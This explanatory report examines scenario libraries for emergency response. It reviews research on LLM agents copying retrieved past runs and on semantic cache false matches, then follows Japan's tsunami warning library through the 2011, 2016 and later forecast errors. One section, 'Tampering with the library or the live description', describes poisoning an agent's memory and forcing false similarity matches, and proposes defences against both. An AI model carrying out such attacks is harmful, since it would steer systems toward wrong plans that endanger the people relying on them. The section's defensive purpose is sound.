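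On average, the system cost half as much as a large model that planned every task, and kept 96.6 percent of its accuracy. The loss was larger on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company accounts, where accuracy fell from 91 to 85.5 percent and wrong answers rose by about 60 percent. The stored plans still helped the cheap model a lot, since it got only 54 percent right when it planned alone. Another small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, reached 90 percent with the same matching rule, so some of the loss may have come from poor adaptation of the plans.

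The researchers also tried accepting keywords that were similar but not identical.

| Keyword match required | Questions matched | Correct answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 46% | 85.5% | $1.86 |
| Over 80% similar | 54% | 83% | $1.15 |
| Over 60% similar | 64% | 77% | $0.93 |

Out of every 100 questions, the system matched 18 more in the last row than in the first, and answered 8.5 fewer correctly. It lost nearly one correct answer for every two extra matches, even though a language model adapted every plan.

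### Agents copy what they retrieve

A larger library can make an agent worse if nobody checks what goes into it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this with three agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. One wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about hospital records, another predicted a car's path over the next three seconds in 2,000 traffic situations, and a third identified attacks on connected devices in 1,200 samples of network traffic. For each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks and their outputs. The researchers varied which finished tasks each agent could add to its library. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed successfully.

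| Runs added to the library | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that agreed with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The hospital agent did worse with 2,411 unchecked records than with the 100 it started with. Having a language model check the records helped the hospital agent a great deal, but with the same kind of checking, the driving agent did worse than it would have with its original library.

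Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. Two further tests with the driving agent provide stronger evidence. In one, the researchers replaced the stored path with the correct one each time the agent retrieved a record. Agents that stored every run, or every run a language model approved, fell further behind this corrected version as errors passed from one run to the next. In the other, they added random errors to the starting library, and performance dropped rapidly within 500 cases even though the agent stored nothing new.

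Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The driving agent showed the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the strongest models of their time.

Some records were bad examples even for tasks that closely resembled them. Xiong and colleagues removed any record that had led to poor results over at least five retrievals. When they judged the results against known answers, success rose from 38.9 to 42.7 percent on hospital-record tasks and from 63.3 to 67.7 percent on network-attack tasks. When a language model judged the results, success on the network-attack tasks fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent under the same rule. Deletion therefore requires a reliable judge and several uses of each record. A fire service would need simulations for most of those uses.

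### How often a close match is wrong

The best measurements of false matches come from semantic caches, which store a language model's past answers and return one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, replayed 60,000 chat requests and 150,000 web searches through such a cache. They report wrong answers as a share of all requests, so dividing by the share of requests answered from the cache gives the chance that a reused answer was wrong.

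| Minimum similarity | Chat: reused | Chat: wrong when reused | Search: reused | Search: wrong when reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11% | 85.6% | 40% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 7% | 28.1% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 7% | 10.9% | 13% |

A minimum similarity of 0.97 let through a share of wrong answers more than twice as large for searches as for chat. The two data sets used different embedding networks, so a minimum tuned on one system may not suit another. Raising the minimum from 0.97 to 0.99 halved reuse in chat but did not make the reused answers more reliable. This may partly be measurement error, since a human check found the labels for right and wrong unreliable at high similarity. Xin and Abouelseoud conclude that the true error rates are lower than the measured ones.

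No single similarity threshold works well because the similarity of two questions doesn't reliably show whether they share an answer. Xin and Abouelseoud give the example of customers asking how to pause a subscription and how to cancel one, which are nearly identical questions that need different answers. Two differently worded questions about whether dogs can eat honey, however, can share an answer. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) reports that the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily and the best threshold varies widely between stored items. A threshold strict enough to separate the subscription questions will reject usable answers about dogs. As the limit on regret showed, scenario libraries also need separate thresholds.

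### A threshold for each stored answer

A 2025 system called vCache learns a separate rule for each stored answer. It records how similar past questions were to the stored one and whether the answer was right for them. From these records, it fits a curve that gives the probability of a correct answer at each level of similarity, and takes a cautious estimate, $\alpha$, from the low end of the uncertainty. If the operator allows an error rate of $\delta$, the cache reuses the answer with probability

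$$\Pr(\text{reuse})=\min\left(1,\frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

Suppose the operator allows an error rate of 1 percent and the stored answer has at least a 95 percent chance of being right. The cache then reuses that answer 20 percent of the time, which keeps the error rate to at most 1 percent (20 percent of 5 percent). The other 80 percent of the time, the language model generates a new answer, and comparing it with the stored one adds a data point to the curve.

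The guarantee holds only if the curve has the right shape and the mix of questions stays the same. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) point out in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* that it also covers errors only as the cache's own feedback measures them. If that feedback comes from the language model, a wrong stored answer can count as right because the model repeats the mistake.

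The method is safe but slow to start. vCache reuses an answer only once that answer has at least four records of its own, and Cui and colleagues found that 33 to 64 percent of decisions involved answers with fewer. At an allowed error of 1 percent, vCache answered 16 percent of chat requests from its store in Cui and colleagues' tests, but only 1.2 percent in Xin and Abouelseoud's. One likely reason is that Xin and Abouelseoud stored every request as a separate item, so each of many near-duplicates received little feedback.

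A single threshold also becomes unsafe when the questions change. Cui and colleagues used a conformal method to set one on the first tenth of a stream of questions ordered by topic. By the end, the error rate was 11 to 12.5 times the allowed level. Their system, Surplus, pools evidence from similar questions and keeps checking itself by sending the language model a random share of the questions it could have answered. If it checks one in ten, each wrong answer it finds represents about nine that reached users. Because the checks are random, this estimate is right on average regardless of the order of the questions. Surplus stayed within the allowed error in all 15 combinations of data and error limit, compared with 14 for vCache.

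A fire service could adopt the random checks by running full simulations, after the season, for a random tenth of the plans its system recommended. The rule for individual items would be harder to adopt, because a dispatcher can't reuse an evacuation plan 20 percent of the time to keep the average error low, and most plans would never have four records.

### Asking another model to check the match

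A system can have a second model read the new question and the stored answer before reusing the answer, instead of relying on the similarity score. Xin and Abouelseoud tested this on matches with similarity between a lower limit and 0.97. A perfect checker would have raised the share of requests answered from the cache by 20 to 28 percentage points at the same error rate. The checker they used, a small general-purpose model that scores how relevant a text is to a question, raised that share by at most about three points on chat. On web searches, it did worse at five of six settings than raising the similarity threshold, and 21 to 50 percent of the matches it approved were wrong, depending on the setting.

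The researchers then trained the same model on matches from each data set, labelled right or wrong. On later requests, it beat the plain threshold at all 18 settings across three data sets. Training used about 11,000 to 60,000 labelled matches and still worked when up to about 30 percent of the labels were wrong. Simulations could produce that many labels for a scenario library by running stored plans in neighbouring scenarios, but the checker would also learn the simulator's errors. Training also made the checker worse on several years of customer-support messages, because the share of correct matches had changed over time.

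The check took about 33 milliseconds, so speed isn't an obstacle for a model this small. Xin and Abouelseoud did not measure how accurate or fast a large language model would be in the same role.

### Whether better models repair a poor match

The evidence is mixed for one defense of retrieval, that a capable model will notice when a stored plan doesn't fit and will change it. In the wildfire staffing test described earlier, most models failed to discount past fire-days that were of little use.

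In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested three newer open-weight models with and without stored experience on household chores in a text simulation, online shopping and simple science experiments. One method, ExpeL, draws general rules from past runs and stores them. On household chores, it raised the success rate of Gemma-4-31B from 73 to 97 percent and that of Qwen3-Coder-Next from 70 to 88 percent, but the rate for Llama-4-Scout, the weakest of the three, fell from 29 to 7 percent. This fits the idea that stronger models make better use of stored material, although Gemma's success rate at shopping fell from 43 to 39 percent with the same method.

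Wang and colleagues also explain that deleting a bad rule may not remove its effect, because the agent has already carried out tasks under that rule and a later review of those runs can produce it again. Their alternative stores only the runs and their outcomes. For each new task, the agent can write fresh guidance from the relevant runs and then discard that guidance. On household chores, this raised Llama-4-Scout's score to 55 percent and Gemma's to 97 percent. The agent still learns from runs that contain errors, but it has to reconsider the lesson each time. None of these tests isolated poor matches, so the results combine the effects of good and bad retrievals.

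Choosing better examples may help more than relying on the model to ignore bad ones. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICL*, built a library of wrong answers to mathematics problems, each with a critique and a label for the type of mistake. They gave a Qwen model five entries before each new problem. Entries chosen by embedding similarity were about as useful as random ones. Accuracy was 87.9 percent with similar entries and 87.4 percent with random ones on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 21.9 and 22.2 percent on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Choosing entries by the mistakes the model was likely to make raised accuracy to at least 93 percent on GSM8K and about 27 percent on AMC23.

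Two problems can both be about trains but lead to different mistakes. The mathematics results support storing the reason a plan fails and retrieving by that reason, as Ihrig and Kambhampati's delivery planner did.

### An evacuation from an unfamiliar fire

A simulated wildfire evacuation gives the most direct comparison between stored experience and a policy learned in advance. In *LLM-Guided Multi-Agent Evacuation Coordination via Episodic Memory and Cognitive Task Analysis*, Sultimov, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation) to train a policy to guide 150 evacuees out of an invented town. All the training fires were on the west side of town. The researchers then moved the fire to the east side without retraining the policy.

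The experiment also included a language model as a commander, which monitored the fire and the traffic and occasionally set routing rules for the whole town. In one version, the commander could use cosine similarity to retrieve records of past evacuations, each with its strategy and outcome. All the records came from fires in the west.

| Guidance | Evacuated, fire in the west | Evacuated, fire in the east |
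|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 48.2% |
| Fixed rule for each side of town | 78.4% | 71.3% |
| Learned policy | 92.6% | 67.1% |
| Learned policy and commander | 92.7% | 74.2% |
| Learned policy and commander with stored evacuations | not tested | 82.5% |

The learned policy did best on familiar fires and worse than a simple fixed rule on unfamiliar ones. With stored evacuations, about 12 more people out of 150 got out, even though none of those evacuations came from the new kind of fire. This is evidence that a language model can adapt experience that doesn't quite match.

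The test was also small. The town and its roads stayed the same, and the stored strategies were broad, such as favouring the southern exit or balancing traffic between routes. A detailed plan that assigns crews to particular roads would probably transfer less well. The researchers did not compare similar evacuations with randomly chosen ones, so the benefit may have come from having any past evacuations to read. Deaths stayed between 7 and 8 percent under every policy, because they all occurred in the simulation's first seven steps, before guidance could help. The gain was that more people got out before the time limit.

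### Tampering with the library or the live description

An attacker who wants a system to recommend the wrong plan can change what is in the library or what the system measures. Adding a harmful plan to the library is called poisoning. It is made more dangerous by experience-following, an agent's tendency to follow a record closely when the stored situation closely resembles the live one. Random errors in Xiong and colleagues' driving library did damage, and an attacker could deliberately attach a bad plan to the kind of emergency that matters most.

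In a forced false match, an attacker alters the input without changing the library, so that the current situation appears to resemble the wrong stored one. Cui and colleagues cite published attacks on this kind of comparison in semantic caches, and defences against them. A similarity threshold offers little protection because the attack is designed to produce a high similarity score.

Agents that store their own runs automatically are the most exposed to poisoning, because anyone who can give them tasks can influence what they store. A scenario library that experts write in advance is safer if only named staff can change it and the system records every change. The wildfire system that Morsali and Khajavi propose would learn from the supervising panel's changes to its plans, so those changes would need the same protection. The system can guard against false matches by comparing measurements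 from independent sources, such as a weather station and a drone, and by asking a person to confirm the conditions the plan depends on. Both defences take time, and neither works if the attacker controls all the sources.

### What emergencies lack

Copying probably also happens in emergencies, because it appeared in tasks as different as writing code and predicting a car's path. The error rates don't carry over, since they depend on the model, the embeddings and how often similar tasks recur. The remedies are even harder to transfer. An office agent that finds no stored plan can wait for a large model to write one, and that plan is usually better. For a fire service, the fallback may take too long. A semantic cache can also learn from cases where it doesn't use a stored answer, because the fresh answer shows whether the stored one would have been right. A fire service that rejects a stored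 plan and sends crews by another route never finds out how the stored plan would have worked.

The lack of repetition is the greatest difficulty. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, study how many checked successes a stored solution needs before a system can trust it. Suppose a good plan works 95 percent of the time and a bad one 75 percent, and a service wants at most a 5 percent chance of trusting a bad plan. Each success multiplies the evidence for a good plan by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, and the evidence has to reach 1/0.05, or 20. With no failures, the number of successes $n$ must satisfy

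$$n\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.75}\ \ge\ \ln 20,$$

which gives 13. A failure divides the evidence by five, so it takes about seven more successes to make up for it. A popular web service can collect 13 uses of a stored answer in minutes. If a severe fire calls for a given evacuation plan once every two years, 13 uses take 26 years, and new roads and houses may have made the plan obsolete by then.

Zhou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this when a system judges each stored solution only by its own checked results. The system can gather enough results to trust the solutions it uses often, but the facts behind rarely used ones change before it can do the same for them.

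Many agents score a plan by adding one point for each success and subtracting one for each failure, which can hide the fact that the plan has gone out of date. If changed facts cut a plan's success rate from 95 to 75 percent, it still succeeds three times for every failure, so its score keeps rising. To detect the change quickly, a failure has to count about seven times as much as a success. In tests on questions whose facts changed over time, agents that gave successes and failures equal weight gave 7 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers as agents using Zhou and colleagues' method. An emergency service can't wait for a plan to fail, so it has to review the plan whenever a road, building or crew it depends on changes.

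## The record of tsunami warning libraries

The Japan Meteorological Agency has based its tsunami warnings on a scenario library since 1999 and has published accounts of two serious underestimates. In 2011, a rapid estimate of an earthquake's size was too low. In 2016, the library had no scenario for a fault running in the same direction as the one that ruptured. The agency made its forecasts more cautious after each underestimate, and some recent warnings have forecast much higher waves than tide gauges recorded.

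The library contains forecasts but no response plans. A search returns the expected wave heights and arrival times for each stretch of coast. These determine the level of warning, and mayors then order evacuations. A false match is still dangerous, because people told to expect a 3 m wave may stay behind a 5 m seawall when the actual wave is higher than the wall.

### A forecast in three minutes

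The library holds more than 100,000 simulations (Ozaki, 2011, *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake*). Each one starts from an imagined earthquake with a given location, depth and magnitude and follows the waves to the coast. When a real earthquake strikes, software estimates these values from seismometer readings and uses the matching simulations to produce forecasts for 66 coastal regions. The first warning goes out about three minutes after the earthquake.

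This live description is much shorter than the wildfire log that Morsali and Khajavi propose, but there is no time to collect more. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *津波警報の改善について* (2012), a presentation on improving the warnings, notes that a tsunami in 1993 reached the coast within a few minutes. About 40 percent of the earthquakes near Japan that caused tsunami damage or led to a forecast began in areas from which waves reach the coast within 20 minutes.

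For earthquakes near the coast, the software considers all nearby stored scenarios rather than only the closest one. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *量的津波予報システムに新たに追加した津波シナリオ*, a paper on scenarios added to the library, the software draws a rectangle around the epicentre, as large as the fault that an earthquake of that magnitude would need. It collects every stored scenario whose fault is centred inside the rectangle, and for each place on the coast it uses the highest wave that any of them predicts.

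This protects the forecast against small errors in the estimated location, but it makes overestimates common. Suppose the rectangle contains five stored faults that predict different heights for a town, and the real earthquake is equally likely to resemble any of them. The town's forecast will then be too high four times out of five.

### 11 March 2011

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. The agency's first estimate was 7.9. That error is much larger than it looks, because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. The moment magnitude $M_w$, which describes the whole rupture, is

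$$M_w=\tfrac{2}{3}\left(\log_{10}M_0-9.1\right),\qquad M_0=\mu A D,$$

where $M_0$ is the seismic moment in newton metres, $\mu$ is the stiffness of the rock, $A$ is the area of the fault that slipped and $D$ is the average distance it slipped. An earthquake of moment magnitude 9.0 has about 45 times the seismic moment of one of 7.9.

The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) explains that the agency's fast scale uses the strongest shaking at periods of up to about five seconds, so it doesn't measure the whole rupture. A magnitude 9 earthquake produces far stronger long-period waves than a magnitude 8, but its short-period waves are almost the same size, so the fast scale levels off near 8. As a result, two earthquakes that need very different warnings give nearly the same reading, a problem called perceptual aliasing.

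The agency also trusted the estimated magnitude because research had led it to expect an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that region. By its own account, it considered the estimated magnitude and location appropriate because both were "almost as expected". But the fast scale would have given a value near 8 for both the expected earthquake and a much larger one, so the reading was no evidence against the larger one. Only the earlier research favoured the smaller earthquake, and it had not allowed for a magnitude 9.

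The table shows how the forecasts for the three worst-hit prefectures changed.

| Time | Basis | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:50 | Fast magnitude of 7.9 | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| 15:14 | Buoy off the coast | over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| 15:31 | Buoys and coastal gauges | over 10 m | over 10 m | over 10 m |

The agency normally checks its first estimate with a moment magnitude about 15 minutes after an earthquake. This time the calculation failed because the shaking exceeded the range of most of the seismometers it needed in Japan. The agency based its first correction on a GPS buoy about 10 km off the city of Kamaishi, which recorded a rapid rise in sea level at around 15:10. It raised its forecasts four minutes later. Ozaki estimates that the first large waves reached the coast at around 15:30, so the second forecast gave people about 15 minutes, and the third came as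 the waves were arriving. Pressure gauges farther out could have allowed an earlier correction, but the agency had no procedure for using them to update warnings.

More simulations would not have corrected the first forecast, because the software would still have searched for a magnitude of 7.9. A similarity threshold would not have helped either, because the library was designed to cover earthquakes of that size in that place. Correcting the forecast required a different kind of measurement, in this case of the sea.

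About 20,000 people died or went missing. The Japan Meteorological Agency concluded that the low forecasts may have led some people to think the waves would not top the seawalls. It also criticized its own reports of the first small waves, such as one of 0.2 m, because they may have persuaded people that the danger was minor. The agency did not estimate how many people delayed evacuating because of the forecasts or the reports.

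### A default for doubtful readings

No established method could measure a magnitude above 8 within three minutes, as Ozaki, Nagaoka and colleagues, in *Tsunami Warning Improvement*, point out. The agency therefore settled for an easier task, which is to recognise within three minutes that the first estimate may be too low. The new system, which began on 7 March 2013, includes several checks for this:

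- Software estimates the moment magnitude directly from the movement of the ground. With the 2011 records, this estimate reached 8.8 within 140 seconds.
- Software compares the strength of slow waves, with periods of up to 1,000 seconds, with that of fast ones.
- Software measures the area of strong shaking, which stretched for about 700 km in 2011 and about 300 km in a magnitude 8.0 earthquake in 2003.

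If the checks suggest an underestimate, the agency ignores the calculated magnitude and bases the first warning on the largest fault expected in the area or on a preset maximum magnitude. In scenario-library terms, the system abstains from the ordinary match and uses a cautious default. The agency deliberately sets the first warning high because a power failure may prevent people from receiving a second one.

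The first warning then describes the waves as "Huge" or "High" and gives no height in metres, because any number would suggest a precision the agency doesn't have. It also compares the expected tsunami with that of 2011. Forecasts in metres follow about 15 minutes after the earthquake, when a better magnitude estimate is available. To make that estimate more reliable, the agency installed 80 seismometers that stay on scale during very strong shaking.

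Ordinary forecasts also became more cautious. An advisory now covers waves of 0.2 to 1 m, a warning covers waves of up to 3 m, and a major warning covers anything higher. The agency announces the upper limit within each class, so it announces an estimate of 6 m as 10 m. While a warning is in force and the measured waves are still small, the agency reports only that it is observing a tsunami.

The checks are a better safeguard than asking whether a reading looks plausible, because they use slow waves and the extent of shaking, which keep increasing with the earthquake's size after the fast scale has levelled off. The 140-second result is encouraging, but it comes from the earthquake that prompted the change, and it doesn't show how often the checks would treat a smaller earthquake as a giant one.

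The default also depends on a judgement of the largest possible earthquake. Before 2011, researchers expected at most a magnitude 8 in the region. If the agency had used that figure as its maximum, switching to the default would have changed the first forecast very little.

### A fault in an unexpected direction

At 05:59 on 22 November 2016, another earthquake struck off Fukushima. The agency estimated its magnitude at 7.3, well within the range of the fast scale. Three minutes after the earthquake, it issued a warning for Fukushima and an advisory for Miyagi, the next prefecture to the north. At 08:04 a wave of 1.44 m, above the advisory range, reached Sendai port in Miyagi. The agency upgraded Miyagi to a warning at 08:09, five minutes after the wave arrived.

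The cause was the fault's strike, the compass direction in which it runs. For that area, the library held only faults running roughly north to south, with strikes of 180° and 195°. The real fault had a strike of 65°, closer to east-west. The direction of a tsunami's highest waves depends on the fault's strike, and the real fault sent more of the tsunami towards Sendai than the stored faults would have.

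Magnitude can't reveal a difference in fault direction, because the formula for seismic moment includes the fault's area and the distance it slipped but not its direction. The live description also left out the direction, and the library had no scenario with the right one. Using the highest of the nearby forecasts didn't help, because the five faults behind those forecasts all ran in roughly the same direction.

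Later measurements also failed to expose the error. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *平成28年11月22日福島県沖の地震における津波警報等の評価*, its evaluation of the warnings, goes through them in order:

1. The moment magnitude was only 6.9. Because this was lower than the first estimate, the agency saw no reason to raise the warning.
2. The signals from some offshore gauges were hard to distinguish from other changes for a while. At about 06:30 and 06:40, readings from offshore pointed to coastal waves of 0.7 m and 0.4 m, both too low for a warning.
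3. The highest wave at Sendai was a late one. It had bounced off the Fukushima coast and curved round into Sendai Bay, where reflected waves overlapped.

In the stored simulations, the later waves at Sendai were only about as high as the first. When the agency reran the search using a fault with the correct strike, it produced a warning for Miyagi from the start.

Kuramoto, Suppasri and Imamura (2018), in *Summarizing of the Lessons from the 2016 Fukushima Earthquake*, reached the same explanation independently. They simulated 3,168 scenarios off Fukushima and Miyagi and found that a magnitude 7.0 earthquake could send a wave of more than 1 m into Sendai port, depending on the strike. The library also assumed that one side of the fault was pushed up over the other, whereas in 2016 the two sides pulled apart. Hayashi, Kiyomoto and colleagues (2024), in *Modification of the Pre-Computed Tsunami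 Database for Real-Time Tsunami Forecasting*, add that this second mismatch, unlike the one in strike, had no effect on the forecast.

The Japan Meteorological Agency first added scenarios for the area off Fukushima. It then compared the library with real earthquakes around the whole coast and added 93 new strikes in 68 areas where the library's strikes differed from the real ones by 30° or more. The agency simulated each new strike at four magnitudes and six depths, and these 2,232 simulations enlarged the library by only about 2 percent. The Fukushima change came in March 2017 and the national one on 17 July 2018, according to *津波予報データベースを全国的に改善* (2018), the agency's announcement of the improved library.

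Hayashi and colleagues suggest placing scenarios efficiently by making the forecasts of neighbouring scenarios differ by similar amounts. The library needs more strikes where a change of strike alters the forecast a great deal, and only one where it makes little difference. This is close to the earlier idea of placing scenarios where the required plan changes.

The additions would also have made some past warnings less accurate. The Japan Meteorological Agency had issued advisories or warnings for 54 earthquakes since 1999, and for 43 of them its procedure required a search of the library of nearby earthquakes. When it repeated those searches with the new scenarios, the warning level rose for four earthquakes and did not change for the others. The higher level was right for the 2016 earthquake. For the other three, the original level was already too high, since the highest wave recorded in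 the affected regions was 12 cm, too small even for an advisory.

The real number of extra alarms could be higher. The agency tested only earthquakes for which it had already issued an advisory or a warning, so the test can't show how often the new scenarios would produce an advisory for an earthquake that originally had none.

*量的津波予報データベースの改善に向けた検討* (2019), the Japan Meteorological Agency's plan for the next version of the library, keeps the assumptions that every fault slopes at 45° and slips straight up its slope. The library therefore has no scenario for a fault whose sides slide past each other horizontally. Such faults usually lift less water, so the library will tend to forecast waves that are too high, unless something else adds to the waves.

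### Landslides and volcanoes

Indonesia's warning centre has a library of precomputed tsunamis and also runs a fast live model. The live model can start from the earthquake's actual location and magnitude, which avoids the gap between a real earthquake and the closest stored one. In the first minutes, however, it still has to assume how the fault is oriented and how it slipped. It also assumes that the earthquake alone moved the water, which was probably not true in Indonesia in 2018.

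On 28 September 2018, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck the island of Sulawesi on a fault whose sides slid past each other. About five minutes later, the centre issued a warning of waves between 0.5 and 3 m for part of the nearby coast. Waves several metres high reached the city of Palu within minutes of the earthquake, and landslides around its narrow bay probably made them higher. The centre ended the warning after about half an hour. Officials explained that the nearest working gauge, about 200 km away, had recorded a rise of only 6 cm. The waves had struck Palu while the warning was still in force, although many people blamed the deaths on the early cancellation. The more serious problems were that the waves arrived almost at once and that neither the library nor the live model included the landslides.

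On 22 December 2018, part of the volcano Anak Krakatau slid into the sea between Java and Sumatra, causing a tsunami that killed more than 400 people. No large earthquake had occurred to trigger a search of the library or a run of the live model, so the centre issued no warning. Officials at first attributed the waves to a high tide.

A model run during the event can replace a poorly matched stored scenario, but it can't forecast a tsunami whose cause is missing from its inputs. In both disasters, timely evacuation would have required sea-level gauges close to the source or people who knew to leave the shore without waiting for an official message.

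A milder case occurred near the Japanese island of Torishima in October 2023. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *National Report*, written for the other countries in the Pacific warning system, lists the location, depth and magnitude of the source as unknown. The agency therefore had no values with which to search the library. It issued an advisory at 06:40 local time on 9 October and revised it four times in the next two hours. The highest wave, 0.7 m on the island of Hachijojima, came 37 minutes after the first advisory and was within the advisory range. Waves reached gauges as far away as Okinawa. The agency mentions two proposed causes, a series of earthquakes or the sound waves that earthquakes send through the ocean.

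A few days earlier, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake had struck the same area. The agency based its forecast for that event on the tsunami from a previous earthquake there, and the forecast agreed with the observed waves. A record of a real event can therefore be used where a simulation would be unreliable, provided the new event has the same cause.

The agency now has a separate procedure for volcanic eruptions that doesn't use the library. If a plume rises above about 15,000 m, the agency announces that a tsunami is possible. It then watches satellite images, air pressure and sea level, and normally issues an advisory or a warning when the sea has risen far enough to meet the criteria. People get less notice than after an earthquake, because the agency can't measure the tsunami until part of it has arrived somewhere.

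Japan also combines a library with live simulation for distant earthquakes, whose tsunamis take hours to arrive. The library supplies a quick first forecast. A live simulation that starts from a fuller analysis of the fault then becomes the main basis for warnings, and forecasters correct it with past records and readings from overseas gauges.

### Warnings since 2024

The table compares four recent warnings with the waves recorded in Japan. The heights in the second column are the upper limits of the warning classes.

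| Earthquake | Forecast for the most threatened coast | Highest waves reported |
|---|---|---|
| Noto, January 2024 | 3 m, then 5 m | 0.8 m at gauges, 3 to 4 m in field surveys |
| Kamchatka, July 2025 | 3 m | 1.4 m |
| Aomori, December 2025 | 1 m, then 3 m | 0.7 m |
| Off Iwate, April 2026 | 3 m | 0.8 m in early reports |

The magnitude 7.6 Noto earthquake struck the coast of the Sea of Japan at 16:10 on 1 January 2024. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued a tsunami warning two minutes later and raised it to a major warning at 16:22, after slow seismic waves had given a higher magnitude. The forecast tsunami heights were about 5 m for Ishikawa prefecture and less than 3 m for neighbouring coasts, according to Italy's geophysics institute (INGV, 2024).

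These forecasts were much higher than the tide gauge readings, which peaked at 0.8 m. But the gauge at Suzu, near the tip of the peninsula, stopped working immediately after the earthquake (The Japan News, *Post-quake tsunamis in Noto peninsula and Niigata prefecture reached up to 3m*, 2024), and surveyors later found traces of much higher water. *津波の数値解析、痕跡調査*, a presentation of simulations and field surveys by Suppasri and Masuda, gives 3 to 4 m for the city of Joetsu, which was outside the area of the major warning. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Seismic Activity of "the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquakes"* (2024) gives 5.8 m for one park in the city.

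Judged by those traces, the forecast for Joetsu was too low, although the two heights aren't directly comparable. The 5.8 m is a run-up height, the highest point the water reached on land, while the Japan Meteorological Agency forecasts the height of the wave at the coast. The agency calls its revised forecast generally consistent with the observed tsunami, which is fair for the overall pattern but less so for Joetsu.

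The first wave reached the gauge at Toyama at 16:13, one minute after the first warning. Suppasri and Masuda examine whether an undersea landslide in Toyama Bay explains this early arrival. If it does, part of the tsunami came from a source the library did not include, even though the overall forecast was useful.

The first magnitude estimate for the July 2025 Kamchatka earthquake, off eastern Russia, was again too low. Okagaki and McCreery list the warning centres' messages in *Significant events*. The agency's first bulletin for other countries in the region went out about 20 minutes after the earthquake and used the precomputed library with a magnitude of 8.0. The second came more than an hour later and used 8.7, about eleven times the seismic moment. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii also began with 8.0 and corrected it to 8.7 after 52 minutes. The final magnitude was 8.8.

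*Tsunami can travel vast distances before striking, warn Japanese researchers* (Asia News Network, 2026) puts the highest waves in Japan at up to 1.4 m, which is within the range that a warning covers. The early error was less harmful than in 2011 because the waves had far to travel, so forecasters had time to correct it before they reached Japan. Forecasters did not have that time for the coasts of Kamchatka, where the waves reached 17 m.

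In December 2025, the correction made the forecast less accurate, at least by the gauge readings. Two minutes after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori, the agency issued an advisory for waves of up to 1 m. Six minutes later, it used updated seismic data to issue a warning for waves of up to 3 m. Okagaki and McCreery report waves of 10 to 70 cm, so the original advisory would have been enough. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8* records that the agency reduced the warning to an advisory at 02:45 the next morning, about three and a half hours after the earthquake, and lifted the advisory at 06:20.

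The next warning, in April 2026, followed the same pattern. After another magnitude 7.5 earthquake, the agency warned of waves of up to 3 m. The Independent's *First tsunami waves hit Japan's coast as earthquake damage is reported* (2026) reported waves of 80 cm at the port of Kuji and 40 cm at Miyako. The agency later reduced the warning to an advisory.

### The cost of warning too high

A needless evacuation usually does far less harm than a missed one, since people lose a night's sleep or a day's work, but it can also be dangerous. In 2016, drivers leaving the coast met commuters on their way to work, and traffic jams formed. Tohoku University's *Modeling the Tsunami of 22 November 2016 in Fukushima* (2016) notes that traffic jams had already been a problem in 2011, and that walking remains the basic advice for most people. If a needlessly high warning puts more cars on the road, the traffic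 can trap those who live closest to the water. Cautious forecasts therefore require evacuation routes that can carry everyone who leaves because of them.

Repeated overestimates may also make people slower to leave. Okagaki and McCreery express this concern about a related message, which Japan issues after some large earthquakes to say that an even larger one has become more likely. A larger earthquake is expected to follow only about 1 in 100 of these messages. The two want the public to understand this in advance so that trust doesn't decline. None of the tsunami cases includes data on whether people who left for a small wave stayed home the next time.

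An error in the live description can also cause a large false alarm. On 16 October 2026, the agency's earthquake early warning system, which forecasts shaking and is separate from the tsunami library, issued an alert for a magnitude 9.9 earthquake. Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) reports that the alert covered a wide area from northern to central Japan and disrupted trains. The real earthquake, which the system had put in the wrong place, had a magnitude of 6.9 and was about 160 km below Kamchatka. The strongest shaking in Japan was 1 on a scale that goes up to 7, and the agency cancelled the alert after eight minutes. News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* reports that the agency announced a month later that it had repaired two separate malfunctions.

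No earthquake on record has exceeded magnitude 9.5, so a simple plausibility check could have stopped this alert. In 2011, the same kind of check was falsely reassuring because the wrong value was within the ordinary range. A warning system needs to flag impossible readings, and it also needs a separate measurement to check expected readings from an instrument near its limit.

### Error rates

These cases show how particular forecasts went wrong, but not how often the library fails. To measure that, the agency would have to count every earthquake for which it searched the library, including those where it issued no warning and no wave came. Its test of 54 earthquakes left those out. The better-known cases are also a biased sample, because warnings attract more study when many people die or the forecast is badly wrong.

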